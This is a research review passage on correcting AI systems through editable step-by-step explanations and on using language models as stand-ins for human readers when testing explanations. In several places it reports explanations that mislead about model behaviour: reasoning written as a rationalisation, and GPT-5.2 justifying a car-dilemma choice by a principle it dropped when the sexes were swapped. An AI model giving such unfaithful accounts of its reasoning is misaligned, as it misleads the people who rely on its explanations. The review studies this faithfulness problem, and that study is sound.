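*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) describes STEPS, a tool for querying databases that explains a query in numbered steps of plain English. When a user edits a step, the tool regenerates only that part of the query. Both simulated and real users corrected its answers. A simulated user who found every error and corrected it clearly raised accuracy from 57.6% to 97.9%.

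The real users were 24 people from Purdue University mailing lists. Ten had never used SQL (the language of the queries), ten knew the basics, and four were fluent. They had ten minutes for eight tasks with each of three tools, *STEPS* and two rivals.

| Result | *STEPS* | Drop-down menus | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (average) | 6.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Tasks completed correctly (average) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
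| Correct, as a share of those completed | 86% | 68% | 57% |
| Correct, as a share of all eight | 71% | 44% | 21% |

The time limit and the choice of tasks account for some of the gap between real and simulated users, so human error doesn't explain all of it. Still, the study is the best evidence that ordinary people can correct a system through its steps. People who had never used SQL did about as well as the rest. But we can't separate the benefit of editing the steps from that of reading them, because the rival tools had no step-by-step explanation.

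Participants also had a description of each task, so they could compare every step with what they were supposed to ask for. A person can correct a sub-question from "capital" to "official language" in the same way, without knowing the answer to either, but correcting a sub-answer from "Simple Minds" to "U2" requires knowing who sang the song. The results from *STEPS* therefore probably apply much more to wrong sub-questions than to wrong sub-answers.

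### Corrections that carry over to other questions

In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) had people correct facts used by TeachMe, a system that supports each answer with a short proof. In one example, the system answers that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. The system repeats its answer, but its new proof includes the claim that magnets attract copper. Once the user marks this claim as false, the system answers correctly. It stores both corrections and uses them for later questions, such as one about a copper pan.

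Eight people from the researchers' organisation, the Allen Institute for AI, corrected TeachMe's wrong answers to five science questions. They averaged 2.7 actions per question and 19 minutes for the whole session, and afterwards the system got 97% of these questions right. On 26 related questions that the users hadn't seen, its accuracy rose from 38% to 55%.

Across the eight users, those 26 questions produced 208 answers. The stored corrections fixed 41 of the wrong answers (about 32%) and spoiled 7 of the right ones (about 9%). This was a clear gain because the system had been mostly wrong. At the same rates, a system that was right 80% of the time would become slightly less accurate. One of the 7 spoiled answers was to a question about which animal has gills. A stored fact about animals navigating by magnetic patterns led the system to change its answer from salmon to penguins.

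A larger test with a simulated user had the same problem. The simulated user supplied the key fact for every training question that TeachMe got wrong, and accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%, a net gain of 22 correct answers. But 74 wrong answers had become right, so about 52 right answers had become wrong. An edit that applied only to the current question would not change the answers to other questions in this way. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also examined 50 of the repaired answers and found that about a quarter rested on irrelevant facts and incoherent proofs.

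### Developers who have the answers

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes corrections by developers at Ought, which built Elicit, an assistant for reading research papers. The developers had the correct answer to each question. When the system answered wrongly, they searched its trace for the component that had failed and changed the program, so each correction could affect every later question.

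One task was to decide whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. In all 14 trials that the original system misclassified, it had failed to find the part of the paper that stated this most clearly. The developers changed the system to check every paragraph, and accuracy on 48 trials rose from 71% to 98%. Accuracy at describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 trials. On two other tasks, the developers' changes raised accuracy from 53% to 70% and from 38% to 69%.

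The traces also showed that nearly all of the new version's improvement came from checking each paragraph, and little from looking for a placebo group among the trial's groups. A simple keyword search classified 94% of the trials correctly, so classification hardly needed a language model, but the same search described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

This is good evidence that traces help experts debug when they know which answers are wrong. It doesn't measure how much the traces contributed, because no developers worked without them. Developers might have tried some of the improvements anyway, such as adding worked examples to a prompt.

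### Control when there is no right answer

Two studies gave ordinary users tasks with no single right answer, so they measure users' control over the output better than their ability to correct answers. For *AI Chains* (2021), Wu, Terry and Cai recruited 20 employees of a large software company who weren't machine learning specialists. Participants either rewrote critical feedback in a friendlier way or made French flashcards, once with a single prompt box and once with a chain of editable steps. Two raters who didn't know which tool had produced each result preferred the result from the chain 85% and 80% of the time on the two tasks.

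Participants rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the prompt box. With the chain, 36% of their runs repeated the previous run unchanged, compared with 51% with the prompt box. When they made edits, they refined the model's output instead of deleting it or writing their own in 77% of edits with the chain and 41% with the prompt box.

The better results may have come from how the researchers split the task into steps, rather than from people's edits to those steps. A third group that received the chain's unedited output would have shown whether the edits helped.

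*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two editable displays, which isolates the effect of the layout better. Sixteen chatbot users worked through personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. One display showed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as plain text. The other, called Hippo, arranged it as a tree of topics and paused at certain points to ask for the user's input.

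| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Plain text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the steps | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Made sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 |
| Aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confident in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 |

The first four differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. Confidence rose, but the study could not test whether the decisions were better. Seven people were more cautious with Hippo. Another seven were less cautious, some because they trusted a response they had helped shape.

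People rarely edited unless Hippo prompted them to. With the plain text, only four of the 16 people added anything of their own, and one said, "I don't know where to start." This is a serious obstacle to correction, because a system can easily prompt users for their preferences but can't identify which of its own facts are wrong.

### From a successful edit to a genuine explanation

A successful edit is good evidence that the changed step can influence the answer, as long as a rerun without the edit doesn't bring the same improvement. It is weaker evidence about how the model reached its original answer. Suppose a model recalls the wrong year for U2's formation and writes reasoning to fit it. If a user adds the correct year, 1976, to that reasoning, the model will probably answer 1976, since models often use facts in their prompts. The edit can therefore succeed even if the original reasoning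 was a rationalisation. ModularQA's design already guarantees that the steps can influence the answer, so a successful edit there adds little evidence of faithfulness.

A successful edit also does not show that users could have found the faulty step on their own, because most of the people who made corrections in these studies had help that ordinary users lack.

| Study | Who made the corrections | What they had to go on |
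|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | A program, with crowdworkers rewording its sub-questions | The correct query |
| Zhou and colleagues | A program, checked against students | Reference solutions, for the program |
| *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* | 24 users, and a program | A task description for the users, the correct query for the program |
| Dalvi Mishra and colleagues | 8 colleagues, and a program | Knowledge of school science for the colleagues, the key facts for the program |
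| Reppert and colleagues | Developers | The correct answers |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 software company employees | A writing goal |
| Pang and colleagues | 16 chatbot users | Their own preferences |

In the study by Lim and colleagues, readers of sub-questions named the faulty step in 73% of flawed traces and raised false alarms on 21% of sound ones. Suppose they could edit the steps of a system that is right 80% of the time, and knew the right replacement for half of the faulty steps they found. By a rough calculation, their repairs would raise accuracy by about 7 percentage points, but this gain would disappear if a little under half of their false alarms led to edits that made a correct answer wrong.

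Editing the trace also has to work better than simply telling the system the right answer. *Vis-CoT* (2025) reports that accuracy rose by up to 24 points when people could remove faulty steps from a graph of a model's reasoning and add their own. But the paper compared this with systems that had no human help, and someone who knew the answer could have improved accuracy as much by typing it in.

Editing is most valuable to people like the first user in the U2 example, who know one of the facts but not the answer. The penny example suggests how a trace could help them, since the user's first fact wasn't enough and only the new proof revealed the false belief about copper. A fair test would recruit people with such partial knowledge, let half edit the trace, and have the other half send what they know as an ordinary message without seeing any steps. None of the studies in the table made that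 comparison.

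## Language models as substitutes for human test subjects

Many of the experiments with people used a few dozen participants who each judged a handful of answers, because recruiting and paying people is slow and expensive. Researchers now often replace the participants with a language model. The model reads the explanation and predicts what the system will answer, a method they call automated simulatability.

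### How the score works

The reader model predicts the system's output twice, once without the explanation and once with it. A prediction is correct if it matches what the system really answered, even when that answer is wrong. The score is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

A reader that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

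$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, reader models predicted Qwen3-32B's answers with 71.2% accuracy without its explanations and 81.4% with them, a gain of about 10 points out of a possible 28.8, or 36%.

Some researchers train the model that stands in for a human reader instead of prompting it. Sun trains a second model with the same architecture as the original, and uses how much it gains from an explanation to approximate how useful that explanation would be to people. A near-copy of the system is an odd substitute for a person, since it may pick up on patterns no human reader would notice.

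### Predicting the answers to altered questions

An explanation often gives away the answer it explains. Hase and Bansal designed their experiment with students to avoid this problem, called leakage. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoid it by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is whether the explanation of one answer predicts the system's answers to altered versions of the question.

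In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave the reader a wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

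The main score is precision, the share of altered questions on which the reader's inference matches the system's answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

$C^*$ is the set of altered questions that the explanation is relevant to, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader infers, and $o(x')$ is the system's actual answer. If an explanation implies answers to six altered questions and the system's actual answers match five of them, its precision is 83%. A second score, generality, is higher when the altered questions differ more from one another.

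Average precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions that need several facts. It was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012). But Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers predicted without an explanation, so we can't attribute all of the 80% to the explanations.

People made the inferences on those questions, and the researchers checked whether GPT-4 could have replaced them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.49, and people agreed with each other at 0.50. This is encouraging, but the task was unusually strict, since the people had passed a qualification exam and were instructed to work out what the explanation logically implied. GPT-4 may therefore substitute well for careful annotators but poorly for someone skimming a trace.

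### The case for explanations

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of the recent tests, with 18 models, five reader models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person and asked for a prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The altered question in each pair usually described another case from the same dataset that differed in one or two features.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points (11% to 37% of the possible gain). Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations achieved 30% to 36% of the possible gain, and the borrowed ones 28% to 33%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But about nine-tenths of the benefit came without any such knowledge, since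 a borrowed explanation can't be based on how the original model reached its answer.

Part of the gain also came from correcting the reader models' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When a system gave the same answer to both questions, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. People without this tendency would have less to gain. The two strongest reader models gained about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

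For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also compared explanations written for users with the raw reasoning. The explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722, but the explanations led to better predictions. The researchers suggest this is because useful information is harder to find in a long text, and because only the explanations came from a prompt asking for the important features. In the rating study by Bhambri and colleagues, people also found raw reasoning the hardest kind of trace to follow. Neither result shows that the shorter text is a better record of the model's computation.

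The gain was smaller on a set of questions about social stereotypes, the only question-answering dataset the researchers tried. The two models they tested on it achieved 9.4% and 2.9% of the possible gain, compared with about 35% in the main experiment. For 6% to 15% of the altered questions, all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. They call such explanations highly misleading, though their count includes cases that the readers might have got wrong without the explanation.

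### People and models on the same task

Hong and Roth gave the altered-question task to both people and language models, so their study is the most direct check on whether models can substitute for people. With explanations, the 28 participants' accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 appeared to gain far more from the explanations.

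| How the researchers altered the question | Gain for people (points) | Gain for GPT-4.1 (points) | GPT-4.1 if it had to guess (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new one | -2 | 20.5 | 10 |
| GPT-4 wrote a new one | 1 | 14.9 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3 wrote a new one | 0 | 18.0 | 9 |
| Reversed a condition | 4 | 18.6 | 7 |
| Added background facts | 6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Replaced a key term | 4 | 15.1 | 8 |
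| Made a quantity or claim stronger or weaker | 2 | 23.4 | 10 |

The scoring exaggerates the difference. GPT-4.1 could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, whereas people had to choose yes or no. Explanations made GPT-4.1 guess much more often. On the questions that GPT-4 wrote, GPT-4.1 guessed 77% of the time without explanations and 92% with them, but its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 86% to 88%. The last column of the table shows the estimated gain if GPT-4.1 had tossed a coin whenever it declined. That gain is roughly half as large, but still well above the human participants' gain.

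Both people and models predicted better with explanations on average, but the explanations helped them on different kinds of question. People gained most when the altered question included extra background facts, while GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing on those questions because it already did well. The ranking of question types for people is uncertain because there were only 100 human predictions for each type. On individual questions, people and the model judge chose the same answer about 60% of the time, not much more than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

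Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, much more than their accuracy did. Some dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. This false confidence in people matters a great deal for appropriate reliance, but a gain in a model's accuracy does not reveal it.

### Readers that solve the task themselves

A reader model can also score well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which repeated and extended the experiments in *ConSim* (2025), an earlier test with model readers. The reader model was given some explanations of a text classifier, such as one that sorted biographies by profession, and then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts.

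The classifier had mislabelled half of the new texts, so a reader that labelled every text correctly would have matched it only 50% of the time. But on several datasets, reader models given only a task description and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time. To match 70 labels out of 100, they must have repeated at least 20 of the classifier's 50 mistakes. They had no information about this classifier, so the same texts were probably hard for both.

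Adding explanations changed few predictions, and the quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. One method linked the label "dentist" to words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while another presented words like "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it, yet both scored 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling the reader to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

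An obvious remedy is to hide the class names, so that the reader has to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that only named the class, so that a text labelled Class_0 came with the word "surgeon". It beat every real method, even though it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. Once the reader knew what the hidden labels meant, it could go back to solving the task itself.

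The researchers leave open the possibility that readers sometimes use explanations. The gains were small but real for three of the four reader models, and clearest on a difficult task with similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. All the readers were fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might make better use of the explanations.

### What goes wrong with question-answering traces

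Both shortcuts are easy to take in question answering. A reader model that already knows when U2 formed can predict a pipeline's correct answer without the trace, so even a perfect trace cannot improve the prediction. If the pipeline mistakes the band for Simple Minds and answers 1977, the reader model can copy that answer from the last line of the trace.

Over many questions, the gain would be the share on which the pipeline's answer differs from the reader's, so a pipeline that made more mistakes would get a higher score for its explanations.

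Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, tested a real pipeline with both people and models as readers. Their system, Plan-of-SQLs, answers a question about a table by running a series of simple database commands and shows the table after each one. In their forward prediction test, readers saw the steps but not the answer. People and models made the same prediction up to 90.59% of the time, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models could be an effective proxy for people. But the last command produces the answer, so two readers who carry out that command will make the same prediction even if neither followed the rest of the plan.

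Altered questions don't remove the problem entirely. In a later experiment, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) paired different questions about the same Wikipedia passage. One altered question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning about the original question already included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. This in effect answered the altered question too, so the reader correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

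A model's explanation also helps predict other models' answers. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage.

In the same experiment, reasoning written before the answer raised the reader's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4. Hong and Roth's earlier study had found the two about equally useful to model readers, which is a reason not to rely on any one ranking of formats.

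### Controls for a fair test

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the system's errors, comparing several reader models, choosing tasks that readers can't easily solve from prior knowledge, and adding a baseline that only leaks the label. A test of question-answering traces could apply these ideas, along with the borrowed explanations from Mayne and colleagues' study, as follows.

| Control | What it would reveal or prevent |
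|---|---|
| Take half the questions from those the system got wrong | Readers scoring well just by knowing the right answers |
| Use new documents or invented facts | Readers answering from memory |
| Show some readers only the last sub-answer | A full trace that adds nothing to its last line |
| Show some readers another system's trace for the same answer | A trace that helps only by supplying facts about the subject |
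| Make readers guess every time | A gain that comes from greater willingness to guess |
| Repeat the test with several reader models | A result that depends on one model's habits |

The altered question must also be chosen carefully. After the faulty trace about Simple Minds, researchers could ask the pipeline to name the lead singer of the band that sang "With Or Without You". A reader that ignored the trace would predict Bono, one that copied its last line would predict 1977, and one that understood the mistake would predict Jim Kerr, the singer of Simple Minds. No published study appears to have tested sub-question traces in this way.

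### From model readers to human readers

Language models standing in for human participants sometimes lead to the same conclusions. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of two kinds of explanation with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, though some matched people better than others. But *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that GPT-4o missed people's biases and introduced its own, so the simulation and the human experiment led to different findings.

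*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of 156 experiments from psychology and management in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Many tests of explanations with people have found no clear benefit, and those are the results that a simulation is most likely to get wrong.

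With good controls, a gain for model readers shows that a trace contains information that someone could use to predict the system's behaviour. This makes the method useful for choosing which of twenty trace formats to try on people, or for finding a flaw in an experiment before paying participants. It can't show whether people would find that information or how much they would benefit. A lack of gain is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to use a good trace. The usual score also doesn't measure whether people would get tired, raise false alarms or become too confident.

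Hullman and colleagues consider simulations suitable for exploring ideas, but think that confirming a claim about people also requires human data. They recommend statistical calibration, which in its simplest form means giving the same questions to people and models, measuring the average difference, and correcting the models' results on a larger set by that amount. How far this reduces the number of participants needed depends on how closely the models' answers track people's. With agreement of around 60%, as in Hong and Roth's study, researchers would probably need almost as many participants as they would without the models.
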